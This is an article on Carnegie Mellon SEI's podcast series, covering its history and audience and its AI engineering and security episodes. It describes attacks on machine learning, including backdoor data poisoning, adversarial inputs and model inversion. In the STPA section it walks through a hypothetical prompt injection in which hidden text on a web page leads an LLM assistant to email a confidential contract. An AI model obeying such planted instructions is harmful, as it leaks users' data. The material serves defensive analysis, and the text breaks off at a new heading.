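# The SEI Podcast Series: Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on AI engineering and security

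## The institute, the podcast and its listeners

The SEI Podcast Series is the interview podcast of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that works mainly for the US military. In a typical episode, one SEI employee spends about 25 minutes asking colleagues about a tool they built or a study they finished. The series began in October 2006 with computer security as its subject. It had added episodes on software development by 2012 and added machine learning around 2018, and about half of new episodes are now about AI. The directory Play Podcasts listed 431 episodes in June 2026, roughly 180 hours of audio. The university's *Podcasts at CMU* recommends the series to industry professionals, researchers and anyone else interested in the field.

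### The institute

The SEI began work in early 1985. It is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research body that the US government pays for and an outside organization runs. The government sets up such centers for long-term work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as well. Carnegie Mellon runs the SEI, so the researchers on the podcast are university employees, not civil servants. The SEI's sponsor is the Department of Defense, which SEI episodes of 2026 call the Department of War.

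The Department of Defense, the Software Engineering Institute's sponsor, provided 61 percent of its funding in fiscal year 2018, according to the institute's *2018 SEI Year in Review*. The Department of Homeland Security and other federal agencies provided 35 percent, and 4 percent came from outside the federal government.

The podcast started in the CERT Division, which does the institute's cybersecurity work. At the division's center is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the SEI founded in 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled computers across the early internet. Lynch (2017), in *Stempfley Named Director of Software Engineering Institute's CERT Division*, calls CERT/CC the world's first computer security incident response team. People who find software flaws can also report them to CERT/CC, whose analysts then contact the companies with affected products.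 The Software Engineering Institute (2021) called this a hub-and-spoke model when it introduced an episode on how to handle more reports and get the parties to collaborate more.

The Software Solutions Division develops methods and services for organizations that depend on large software systems. It aims for results that are "predictable, affordable, and sustainable" (Software Engineering Institute, 2018). The SEI set up its youngest division, the AI Division, in 2021. *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021) names Matthew Gaston as its head. The division works on AI engineering, the SEI's name for the discipline of building AI systems that work reliably in real use. The divisions overlap on the podcast. CERT staff present much of the AI work, and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team grew out of the same tradition as CERT/CC.

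In June 2025 the Department of Defense renewed Carnegie Mellon University's contract to run the SEI for another five years. The university's announcement, *Renewed Mission*, lists among the institute's achievements the Capability Maturity Model Integration, a framework for judging how well an organization manages its software work, and a contribution to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a security scheme for defense suppliers. The SEI therefore has a history of creating frameworks for judging software organizations, and several of the AI episodes present new ones.

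The SEI's leadership has changed since the renewal. Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general who had commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory, announced in February 2026 that he would step down as director after more than two decades. Over that time the SEI's annual funding more than tripled, and its total funding came to nearly $3 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*. Nielsen agreed to stay until the university found a successor, and was still director when he appeared on the podcast in July. On November 2, 2026, the university named Jason M. Brown to the post, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO* (2026).

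### From security for executives to Agile for the Pentagon

The podcast began as "CERT's Podcast Series: Security for Business Leaders". Its main interviewer was Julia Allen, a senior CERT researcher who worked on security governance and executive outreach, and Stephanie Losi was the second. The first episodes in the Software Engineering Institute's list for October 2006 were indeed aimed at business leaders and had little for programmers. One treats return on investment as a way to compare security spending, and another urges leaders to make adequate security a non-negotiable requirement of doing business. In CERT's *Evolving Business Models, Threats, and Technologies* (2006), Allen interviewed Tom Longstaff, then CERT's deputy director for technology. Longstaff later left, returned in 2018 as the SEI's chief technology officer, and was a guest again in June 2025 to discuss bringing AI and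 autonomous systems into the military at scale.

The early episodes came with written notes for people who might not listen to the end. The notes for CERT's 2007 episode *The Real Secrets of Incident Management* open with a two-sentence "key message" and an executive summary. The message is that responding to a security incident takes people from across an organization, not only its technicians.

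By 2012 the podcast also had episodes about building software. One from that September, about the institute's work on Agile acquisition, begins with the fact that the Pentagon could take as long as 81 months to develop an information technology system (Software Engineering Institute, 2012). Acquisition is the process by which the military specifies, buys and maintains its systems. Agile is a family of methods in which developers deliver working software in short cycles and adjust it based on what users tell them. Agile fits poorly with defense acquisition because acquisition programs prescribe in advance how a system will be developed.

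Suzanne Miller, an SEI researcher, made this mismatch the subject of the podcast's longest early project. She and a colleague, Mary Ann Lapham, devoted an episode to each of the twelve principles behind the Agile manifesto, a short statement published by a group of software developers in 2001, and to how that principle might apply in the Department of Defense. The Software Engineering Institute (2013) released the first episode, about satisfying the customer through early and continuous delivery, on April 18, 2013. The twelfth, about teams regularly reflecting on how to work better, came out on March 26, 2015. Miller remained a regular interviewer for years afterwards.

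The date when the CERT and SEI series merged is uncertain. Today's archive mixes them from late 2012 on. In the SEI's list for December 2012, a CERT episode on managing disruptive events falls between one on service-oriented architecture and one on smartphones for soldiers. But the archive would look the same if somebody had merged the two series years later. The name "SEI Podcast Series" was in use by December 2013, when the Software Engineering Institute (2013) used it to introduce interviews from a standards meeting. The directory Play Podcasts has the show publishing since 2006, while Rephonic, a podcast database, gave its age in June 2026 as 14 years. The difference would fit a software series that started in 2012 and later took in the older CERT episodes, but it doesn't date the merger.

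### Who interviews whom

The format has hardly changed since. According to Play Podcasts, the median episode lasts 24 minutes and most last between 19 and 31. Among the episodes that Moon.fm lists for March to October 2026, the shortest runs under 13 minutes and the longest just over 49. Most episodes are about a single piece of work. In September 2026, for example, Grace Lewis, a principal researcher who leads the SEI's initiative on tactical and AI-enabled systems, interviewed two machine learning scientists about a quality model for machine learning components.

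Lewis is one of four frequent interviewers. Matthew Butkovic, technical director of risk and resilience in the CERT Division, conducted both 2026 interviews with Nielsen. Eileen Wrubel, who leads the work on software acquisition, hosts most of the episodes on how the military buys and maintains software. Michael Winter, a deputy technical director in CERT, covers vulnerabilities and threats. None of them is a journalist, and they also appear as guests. Butkovic was a guest on a March 2015 episode about the risks of outsourcing (Software Engineering Institute, 2015). A transcript from January 2019 opens with Wrubel introducing Miller, who had been asking the questions for most of the decade.

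Guests from outside the SEI used to appear more often. In CERT's *Using Benchmarking to Make Better Security Decisions*, Allen welcomed back Betsy Nichols, chief technology officer of PlexLogic. Alistair Cockburn, one of the creators of the Agile manifesto, spoke with Miller during a visit to Pittsburgh, in an episode released in October 2014 (Software Engineering Institute, 2014). Etienne Borde came from Télécom ParisTech, a French engineering school. The closest recent example is George Lamb, a guest in June 2025, who directed cloud and software modernization in the office of the chief information officer at the Pentagon, the SEI's sponsor. Play Podcasts and Moon.fm together describe fourteen episodes from January to October 2026, and every speaker they name works for the SEI.

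A defense-funded institute is interviewing its own staff about their own work, which raises the objection that nobody will ask whether the work is any good. The interviewer is often closer to the research than a shared employer would imply. Lewis leads the initiative in which the two machine learning scientists work. In November 2025 two SEI researchers presented a tool for checking AI classifiers, and their interviewer, Linda Parker Gates, was the project's principal investigator. A principal investigator is unlikely to press her own team on whether a rival method would have done better.

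Some episodes also discuss research that a customer commissioned. Congress had told the Pentagon to look for flexible ways to fill its cybersecurity jobs, and the Pentagon commissioned the SEI to study whether a civilian cybersecurity reserve was feasible and advisable. The researchers then discussed their findings with Winter, their colleague, in a March 2026 episode whose title describes the reserve as both feasible and advisable. They may well be right, but listeners hear the argument from the people who reached that conclusion and would have to look elsewhere for opposing arguments.

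The regulation governing FFRDCs partly addresses this objection. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for purchasing, gives these centers closer access to government plans and data than a normal contractor gets. In return, it requires them to act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsor. They may not use their privileged access to compete with private companies. An SEI researcher who tells a program office to test a model before buying it has no model to sell, unlike many people who give talks about AI. Some of the tools discussed on the podcast, such as a program for inspecting the firmware that starts a computer, are open source. The standard opening of the 2019 transcript also discloses the institute's FFRDC status and names its sponsor.

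But the rules address only part of the objection, because they are meant to protect the government from advisers with a commercial stake in the advice. A researcher without such a stake can still overrate her own method. The rules don't govern what an interviewer asks a colleague, or require anyone outside the institute to check a claim before it airs. The disclosure they require goes to the sponsor, not to listeners. The argument that the SEI is independent of its sponsor is even weaker, because the department that funds the institute decides at least every five years whether to continue.

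An episode is probably good evidence of what SEI researchers did and recommend, but weak evidence that their methods work. Judging whether they work requires the underlying paper, and preferably a test by somebody else.

### How many people listen

Nobody outside the institute seems to know how large the podcast's audience is. There are many figures about the podcast, but most of them measure something else.

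Episode totals are the easiest figures to find, but they differ between directories. Podbean had 425 episodes in February 2026, Podder 430 in May, and Play Podcasts 431 and Rephonic 432 in June. New episodes explain some of the difference, but not why Podm8 already had 439 in December 2025 or why the April 2026 interview with Nielsen is numbered 435. Directories also miss episodes. Symby lists one from July 31, 2026 on cyber resilience that is absent from Moon.fm. The totals show that the SEI has kept the series going for twenty years, with 2013 the busiest at 32 episodes, but they don't measure how many people listen.

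Follower counts come closer, and they are tiny. Podbean showed 96 followers in February 2026, and the SEI's account on SoundCloud, an audio-sharing site, had 258 in December 2025. The Software Engineering Institute's *Applying Agile in the DoD* (2018), a repost of Miller and Lapham's first Agile episode, had 133 SoundCloud plays after more than seven years. Three recent episodes, two of them about AI, had one play in total. These figures show that hardly anybody hears the show through Podbean or SoundCloud. They don't measure its whole audience, because both are side channels and people can also get the show through Apple Podcasts and YouTube.

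Ratings are not a much better measure. Chartable listed an average of 4.5 stars from 18 ratings in December 2024, and Rephonic listed the same average from 27 ratings in June 2026. Few listeners of any podcast leave a rating, and those who do tend to like it, so the average is not very informative. The low number of ratings may mean that the general audience is small, though specialist listeners might also be less inclined to leave ratings. Rephonic and Podder both sell estimates of listener numbers. Rephonic describes its demographic data as predictive, meaning that it comes from a model rather than an audience survey.

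Two libraries give some idea of where episodes have circulated. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, has a catalog entry in its library, *Getting Real About Security Governance*, for a 2007 CERT episode, so at least one early episode reached universities. The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's archive of research reports, holds transcripts that anyone in the Defense Department can find, including the Software Engineering Institute's *7 Steps to Engineer Security into Ongoing and Future Container Adoption Efforts*. But the archive routinely collects defense-funded research, so a transcript's presence there doesn't show that an instructor assigned it or that a program manager read it.

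There appears to be no public figure for how many people in the defense community listen, and it can't be estimated from the numbers above. That figure would matter most, because even a few hundred listeners, a poor audience for a general technology show, would be a respectable one if they were the people who write the requirements for military AI systems.

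## 2018 to 2024: from deep learning to AI incident response

### Deep learning for beginners

On June 7, 2018, the SEI released a full-length interview about deep learning with two young data scientists, Ritwik Gupta of the institute's Emerging Technology Center and Carson Sestili of the CERT Division (SEI, 2018). Two short episodes followed in November. The November 27 episode covered attacks on machine learning (SEI, 2018), and by then Sestili had left for Google. The November 28 episode seems to be a clip from the June interview, since the remarks on explainable AI that the institute quoted to advertise it match the June transcript almost word for word.

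The transcript, SEI's *Deep Learning in Depth*, is still a decent introduction. Gupta began with older, "shallow" machine learning, in which a researcher chooses and measures features, such as the pitch, tone and loudness of a voice recording, and the model learns how they relate to the answer. In deep learning, the researcher supplies the recordings and the right answers, and the system works out the useful features itself. Sestili's example was a language he doesn't speak. He may not know that a rising pitch at the end of a sentence means something, but the system can infer it from a million labeled sentences that end that way.

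It does this by passing the data through a chain of transformations, each working on the output of the one before: f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))). In an image, one transformation might pick out edges and another blur away noise. The transformations have to be non-linear because a chain of linear functions is equivalent to a single linear function. Gupta compared the non-linear steps to kinks in a ruler, since a ruler with more kinks can follow more shapes.

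The two had tried this in a contest run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Contestants received about five terabytes of data, which took the pair a week to download, and had to assign each piece of land in the satellite images one of 62 uses, such as airport or hospital. A further category, for false detections, never appeared in the training data. The scenery made the task harder than telling dogs from cats. Crop fields in Kansas have irrigation circles, for example, while those around New Delhi don't, and a patch of American forest can look just like a patch of the Amazon. Neither guest gave a score, and Gupta said they didn't need to win. They wanted to find the limits of their own methods and equipment.

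Sestili spent much of the interview warning about deep learning. He described attacks in which changing one pixel makes a model classify a dog as an airplane, and imagined an enemy doing the same to a self-driving tank. He distrusted studies that reported 98 percent accuracy at classifying malicious software because, as he remembered them, they covered only about 15 families of it. He added that the statistics behind a model's "70 percent" confidence are weak.

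He also doubted that methods built for images or ordinary language would work on computer code. But large language models (LLMs), deep learning systems trained on both text and code, now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### AI engineering and its three qualities

Gupta and Sestili said that a project like theirs needs people who understand hardware, people who understand statistics, and experts who can tell when a model has learned the wrong thing. The SEI soon built a program around observations like this. In October 2020, AIwire (2020) reported that the institute would work with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to develop a discipline of AI engineering. Matthew Gaston, then director of the Emerging Technology Center, said its goals were AI that is scalable, robust and secure, and human-centered. On the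 June 22, 2021 podcast, Rachel Dzombak and Carol Smith discussed how AI engineering could help organizations put AI systems into use, according to the Software Engineering Institute.

Slides by Carnegie Mellon University (2021) define the three qualities:

- Human-centered AI works with people and for them. Its designers have to understand where people will use the system, and notice when those circumstances change.
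- Robust and secure AI operates reliably "when faced with uncertainty or threat". This quality covers testing as well as protection against attackers.
- Scalable AI copes with the size, speed and complexity of a mission. That applies to data and computing, and also to an organization's ability to develop and deploy AI across the whole enterprise.

The satellite contest shows why a team would want all three. A model that labels hospitals correctly in a laboratory is little use to a rescue crew if they can't tell when to doubt it, if smoke over the city confuses it, or if the images take a week to arrive. The qualities can also conflict. For example, training a model to resist attacks takes extra computation, which makes the model harder to scale.

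These definitions are loose and don't say how reliable a system must be to count as robust, or who decides. The SEI published a white paper on each quality in 2021, and ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering* connects the human-centered one to the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. The paper on robust and secure AI had a more practical legacy, a simple way to sort attacks.

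### Making a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing

SEI's 41-minute episode *Managing Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (June 4, 2021) sorts attacks by whether the attacker makes a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. The Software Engineering Institute used the same scheme in a 2023 teaching script, with an example of each type.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In the script's example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs that carry a small mark and labels them as speed limit signs. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so routine testing doesn't reveal the fault, but it misreads a real stop sign when somebody puts the mark on it. Anyone who downloads the model and builds on it can inherit the fault.

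An attacker can make a model do the wrong thing without access to its training, by changing only the model's input. In a well-known experiment, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a model had correctly identified as a panda and added a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise. A person still sees a panda, but the model classified the altered image as a gibbon. The sticker in Gupta's stop sign story from 2018 also fooled recognition systems that nobody had poisoned.

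A model can also reveal things its owner meant to keep private. An attacker can start from random noise, feed it to a face recognition model and keep adjusting the image to raise the model's confidence that it shows a particular person, until a face gradually appears. People shown such a face could match it to the original person more than 80 percent of the time. Other attackers steal the model itself by sending it many queries and using the answers to build a copy.

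The scheme is easy to remember and helps a defender decide whether to look at the data, the inputs or the outputs. It is less useful for choosing a defense because each heading covers several quite different attacks. Methods for detecting poisoned data came up on the podcast later, in 2025 and 2026.

### Why these flaws are hard to patch

An ordinary software flaw is usually in specific lines of code that have an owner. The owner rewrites those lines, issues a patch and announces which versions need it. Several of these steps don't work for flaws in machine learning systems.

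In March 2020 CERT published a warning about models trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. CERT warned that an attacker can take an input that such a model labels correctly and change it very slightly so that the model gives it a different label of the attacker's choosing. Finding such a change takes anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. CERT's examples include eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers on a road that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. CERT knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary layers of protection around the model, together with adversarial training, which means including such altered inputs in the training data. Adversarial training makes an attack much harder but doesn't rule it out.

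Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws like this one received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software flaws. Much security work depends on these numbers. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" in practice means having a CVE number.

The worst problem was the lack of a fix. Researchers couldn't say which lines of code to change or which algorithm to use instead, so a numbered flaw would stay open indefinitely. There was also nobody to report it to, because nobody owns gradient descent. Nor was there a list of which products use which algorithms. Companies seldom disclose this, and the usual scanning tools check software versions, so a security team might never learn that a warning applied to its systems.

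Scoring the flaw didn't work either. When the researchers applied the standard severity scale to CERT's warning, assuming a reasonable worst case, the score was the maximum of 10.0. An algorithm can be used in almost anything, including a car, so the worst case is always severe. They suspected the scale was at fault. The severity fields in the published warning are blank.

CERT/CC's analysts disagreed about how to classify the flaw. It qualified for a CVE number under a strict reading of the rules. Several analysts preferred to list it as a general type of weakness, partly because many organizations must fix numbered flaws promptly and nobody could fix this one. The paper does not resolve the disagreement.

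One of its criticisms also applies to CERT's warning, which shares three authors with it. Researchers like to study tiny changes to an input because the mathematics is manageable, but a real attacker who can alter a file can usually alter all of it and has no reason to keep the change tiny. The tiny-change definition is useful for showing how fragile these models are, but it is a poor guide to what attackers will do.

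Some AI flaws do get fixed. In 2019, Apple addressed a Face ID flaw with a CVE number by improving its machine learning models. Apple owned the model and could send every customer a new one, whereas gradient descent has no owner who can update every system that uses it. General defenses came more slowly. According to the Software Engineering Institute's 2023 script, few had been proven to work, and when one group proposed a defense, another would break it.

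### Five principles and a list of questions

Security was only part of what the Defense Department wanted from its AI. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles:

- Responsible: people exercise judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people involved understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
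- Reliable: each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within that use.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

Few would object to any of these principles, but an engineer told to be equitable doesn't know what to do differently. SEI's *Responsible AI* (2021), a set of slides, is somewhat more specific, breaking traceability into transparent methods, transparent data, auditability and clear documentation.

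Carol Smith and Alexandrea Van Deusen, who made those slides with Dzombak, then helped the Defense Innovation Unit write guidelines for real projects. The unit brings commercial technology into the military. SEI (2022) released their episode about the work on January 11, 2022. The guidelines include questions for the team at each stage of a project, from planning through development to deployment.

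During planning, the team has to define the system's task and how it will measure success against the existing way of doing the job. It also has to establish who the system could harm and how badly. Asking who owns the data and where it came from makes "traceable" concrete, and asking how the team will return to the previous arrangement if the system goes wrong does the same for "governable". During development, the team asks how somebody might manipulate the data or the outputs, and who has the authority to change the system. After deployment, it has to keep checking that the task and the data still match what it built the system for.

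This is a real improvement because an unanswered question is easier to spot than a missing virtue. A manager can see, for example, that nobody has named the owner of the data. But few of the questions set a standard that a project must meet. A team can describe possible harms carefully and carry on regardless, and somebody still has to decide when the harm is too great. On a defense agency's podcast, DTRA (2022), Rhonda Maus quoted the department's later strategy as calling responsible AI "a journey to trust", which gives no standard by which a project could fail.

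The guidelines did receive attention outside the SEI. Jared Dunnmon, the Defense Innovation Unit's technical director for AI, explained them to Federal News Network. He also sat on a Brookings Institution panel, *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), with a British defense official.

### Language models for spies and security analysts

Large language models (LLMs) reached the podcast through the Mayflower project, which the SEI carried out for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from May to September 2023. The project examined how intelligence agencies could set up their own LLM, adapt it to particular intelligence tasks, and judge whether to trust it. An agency can't paste secret documents into a public chatbot, so a stand-alone model was the natural starting point. The question of trust is the hardest, since a model that summarizes one report well may invent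 a detail in the next.

A July 2024 episode dealt with the same problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI had approached the SEI in 2023 to better understand the safety of its models, and three CERT researchers, Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Sam Perl, wrote a paper with two OpenAI employees. They objected to judging LLMs by exam questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* mentions an early study in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on a common exam in penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Passing suggests that a person has some ability to do the work, but an LLM may simply be recalling facts. Perl said a model might know a lot, "but does it know how to deploy it correctly in the right order"?

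The paper instead recommends testing LLMs on the same three kinds of knowledge as a human professional. Theoretical knowledge is what textbooks contain, such as the name of a type of attack. Practical knowledge means solving a self-contained problem, such as finding the flaw in a short program. Applied knowledge means reaching a larger goal in an open-ended situation, such as defending a company's network during a break-in, where the model has to choose its own steps and weigh risks against each other.

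The paper makes 14 recommendations under four headings: define the real-world task, represent it appropriately, make the evaluation robust, and frame the results appropriately. A robust evaluation may need thousands or even millions of questions, and in 2024 the tools to generate enough realistic scenarios, and to let a model act on a live system, didn't exist. On framing, OODA Loop repeats the paper's advice to test several current models or qualify the claims, and to make clear whether a test measures capability or risk. Judging risk also requires a threat model, an account of who might attack and how.

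Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) took that last point further in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argued that even a perfect measure of a model's capabilities wouldn't show how much danger the model adds, because that also depends on whether attackers use it. Their objection is sound, but it makes assessing the risk harder still, because a laboratory can't test what criminals will choose to do.

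OpenAI had an obvious interest in how people test its products, but the advice doesn't make those products look better, because it discounts the kind of exam result that attracts headlines.

The exam result is now out of date, and so is the SEI researchers' expectation that LLMs would support human security staff rather than work autonomously. Models now act as agents, taking many steps on their own, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This strengthens the case for realistic tests, because a model that acts on live systems can do damage that a model answering questions cannot. Lau had urged evaluators to test the larger system that contains the model, rather than the model alone. For an agent, that system includes its tools and permissions.

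### A response team for AI

The SEI announced its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in November 2023 and devoted a podcast episode to it in September 2024. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the team's purpose is to give the United States the ability to address risks from the rapid growth and widespread use of AI. In 2020, Spring and colleagues had already suggested a dedicated response team for open-source machine learning, similar to the teams that served industrial control systems, because ordinary analysts would need new skills to understand the reports.

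Such a team can build on the way CERT/CC already handles reports of other software flaws. Analysts check a report, decide how urgent it is, and look for the cause and possible countermeasures before contacting the affected companies. The companies normally learn of the flaw before the public does, so that a fix is ready when the flaw is announced. Organizations that use the product then find their vulnerable systems and apply the fix.

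The 2020 paper anticipated where AI vulnerability reports would stall. Academic machine learning researchers usually publish an attack at once, without warning anyone who uses the algorithm, and academic careers reward speed. CERT/CC analysts expect a period of confidential notice first. The authors thought a clash between these practices was almost certain and declined to predict which side would give way. They also worried that researchers might stop sharing models if a public flaw number came to be seen as a black mark. The medical device industry gave them some hope. It had started with little experience of handling security reports and improved unevenly as regulators and security teams built relationships with manufacturers.

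Commercial LLMs have made one of these problems easier. When a company runs a model for its customers, the coordinator can contact that company, which can change the model for everyone at once. Models that people download and modify are still difficult to handle, because copies with the same flaw may be running in places that neither the developer nor CERT/CC knows about.

It can also be hard to get a report to the right people. Someone who discovers that a chatbot leaks private data may not know whether this counts as a security flaw, or that CERT/CC exists. With FLARE-AI, a 2026 reporting system, they don't need to know, because it can pass reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. That should help with the lack of communication between AI researchers and security teams that Spring and colleagues described. It can't provide a fix where none is known, and for some flaws the best available response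 may still be the one they suggested in 2020: the system's owner is told that it is vulnerable and reconsiders how to protect it or whether to use it at all.

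## 2025 and 2026: how to test and secure an AI system

### STPA: looking for danger between the parts

When nobody can repair a model, its owner has to protect the system around it. In the episode *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (October 31, 2025), David Schulker and Matthew Walsh, data scientists in the CERT Division, discussed System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way to work out what protection the system needs. STPA looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. The Software Engineering Institute introduced the episode by describing an attack that works even on LLM systems an organization hosts itself. The attacker leaves a hostile prompt on the internet and waits for the system's search engine to find it.

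STPA is older than LLMs and grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. Traditional safety methods look for a broken component, but two parts can each work as designed and still cause an accident together. Leveson argued that most accidents in software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026).

The method has four steps, which Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out in this order:

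1. Define the purpose of the analysis. Analysts list the losses the owner can't accept, such as a death or a leak of secrets, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Model the control structure. They draw which people and components give commands to which others, and what information comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or giving it too late would create a hazard.
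4. Identify loss scenarios. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and then write constraints to prevent it.

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) applied this to a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can each exceed 100 pages. The loss was a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard was a wrong answer. He found 17 unsafe control actions. Some belonged to the LLM, and others to the component that retrieves passages from the orders or to the person who should have checked the output. He then compared the list with the metrics in the LLM literature and found that the metrics didn't help measure the security risks.

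The steps can be applied to the hostile web page, using a hypothetical office assistant that is built on an LLM and can search the web, read its user's files and send email. The loss is that a confidential file reaches an outsider. The hazard is that the assistant can send file contents to an address the user didn't choose. In the control structure, the user gives the LLM a task, the LLM sends commands to the search, file and email tools, and the tools return text to the LLM. A weakness is already visible in the diagram, because the user's instructions and the text of a web page both reach the LLM as words in its prompt. One unsafe control action is a command to email a file that the user hasn't asked to send.

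In the loss scenario, the user asks for a summary of a supplier's website. One page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the latest contract to an address it specifies. The search tool returns the page, as it should. The LLM follows the instruction, the email tool sends a correctly formatted message, and the user receives a good summary.

Somebody testing the LLM alone might try a thousand hostile pages and find that it obeys ten. This is useful, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow. Ten failures would produce only ten bad summaries if the assistant couldn't read files or send email, but a single failure can lose a contract if it has those tools. Testing the LLM alone also points to only one remedy, a better LLM. STPA can identify others that work even when the attacker fools the LLM, such as an email tool that rejects any address the user didn't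 supply, or an assistant that loses access to private files once it has read an outside page. The assistant could also ask the user to approve every message, but the user is part of the control structure too, and may stop reading the messages if there are fifty a day.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) make the same argument in *From Silos to Systems*. Like the SEI, they adapted STPA to AI, and they criticize methods that examine training data or models in isolation for overlooking hazards that arise when components interact.

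*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame that provides the SEI's best evidence about STPA. One team used STPA to defend a drone swarm guarding the perimeter of a base. The other team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version to choose its attacks. The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 at least partly succeeded.

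Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders used tags to recognize their own people. The attackers did better by creating ambiguous signals away from the real threat. The drone automatically left its route to investigate, and the defenders had no countermeasure. Nothing was wrong with the drone's image recognition in that attack, so testing the image model wouldn't have found the problem.

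Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA lets defenders anticipate attacks. But the defenders missed about half of the attacks, and no team defended the same swarm without STPA, so the exercise can't show how much the method helped. Some outcomes also remained open. For example, the researchers said only practical testing could settle whether specially patterned patches would hide an intruder from the drone.

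STPA doesn't give the probability of an attack or prove that the list of hazards is complete. It also takes a lot of skilled work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* says this work, not STPA's value, is what limits its use, and proposes an LLM-based tool to do some of the analysis. Such a tool can make dangerous mistakes, so the researchers ran STPA on it too.

### AIR: does the classifier have the right cause?

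STPA can show that a wrong prediction would be dangerous, but not whether a particular model's predictions are wrong. The November 2025 episode, *From Data to Performance*, presented the AI Robustness (AIR) tool, which checks for one kind of error. A classifier learns which things occur together in its training data, whether or not one causes the other, so it can mislead people who use it to choose between courses of action.

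*Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) gives the example of a military unit that flies drones from two bases, Home and Away. The unit uses a classifier to predict whether a mission will get the images it needs, and its predictions sometimes suggest that the choice of base has little effect. The figures below, which are invented and not from the SEI, show how that could be wrong.

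| Missions that got their images | From Home | From Away |
|---|---|---|
| Easy regions | 18 of 20 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Hard regions | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All regions | 66 of 100 (66%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

Home does 20 percentage points better than the other base in both easy and hard regions. The bases look almost equal overall because Home flies most of the hard missions. A classifier that learned only the overall pattern would predict a difference of 0.02 between the bases, when the real effect of choosing Home is closer to 0.20.

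AIR looks for such mistakes in three steps. In causal discovery, an algorithm uses the data to build a diagram of which variables affect which. The user supplies a file that puts the variables in causal order. For instance, temperature can affect how much ice builds up on a drone, but not the reverse. In causal identification, AIR uses the diagram to find two sets of variables it could adjust for to remove misleading correlations. In causal estimation, it uses each set to estimate the average effect of the choice, with a confidence interval.

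In the illustration, half of all missions go to easy regions and half to hard ones, so adjusting for region gives an average effect of (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.20. With this many missions, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.05 to 0.35. Suppose that adjusting for a different variable, such as the mission's urgency, gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.31. The classifier's value of 0.02 lies outside both intervals, which AIR treats as a sign of significant bias. If the value were 0.20, inside both intervals, AIR would report that the classifier was working as intended. If it were 0.06, inside only the first, AIR would report that the model is probably fine but that the user should consider checking the data behind the second.

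In Testa's drone example, the classifier's value fell outside both intervals. AIR identified the sensitivity of the region and the urgency of the mission as the variables to focus on when retraining.

The result depends on the accuracy of the causal diagram. If the better pilots all work at Home and nobody recorded who flew each mission, AIR can't separate the effect of the pilots from the effect of the base. Both intervals could then be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement wouldn't show that they are right. Small datasets produce intervals so wide that a bad classifier can fall inside them.

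The SEI presents AIR as a way to deal with drift, meaning changes in the world after training. Testa says that AIR's input is usually the file used to train the classifier. That data predates any drift, so an owner who wants to detect drift would have to collect new data first.

AIR also doesn't measure overall accuracy. A classifier can predict quite well while getting the effect of the base wrong, as long as Home keeps flying the hard missions. The error starts to matter when a commander uses the classifier to decide where the next drone should take off.

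Testa called AIR a work in progress in September 2024 and asked for partners to test it. A year later it was free and open source, but the institute was still looking for Defense Department partners to use it and give feedback, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*. So far, the argument for using AIR is mainly that its statistical approach makes sense.

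### Data poisoning: 250 documents are enough

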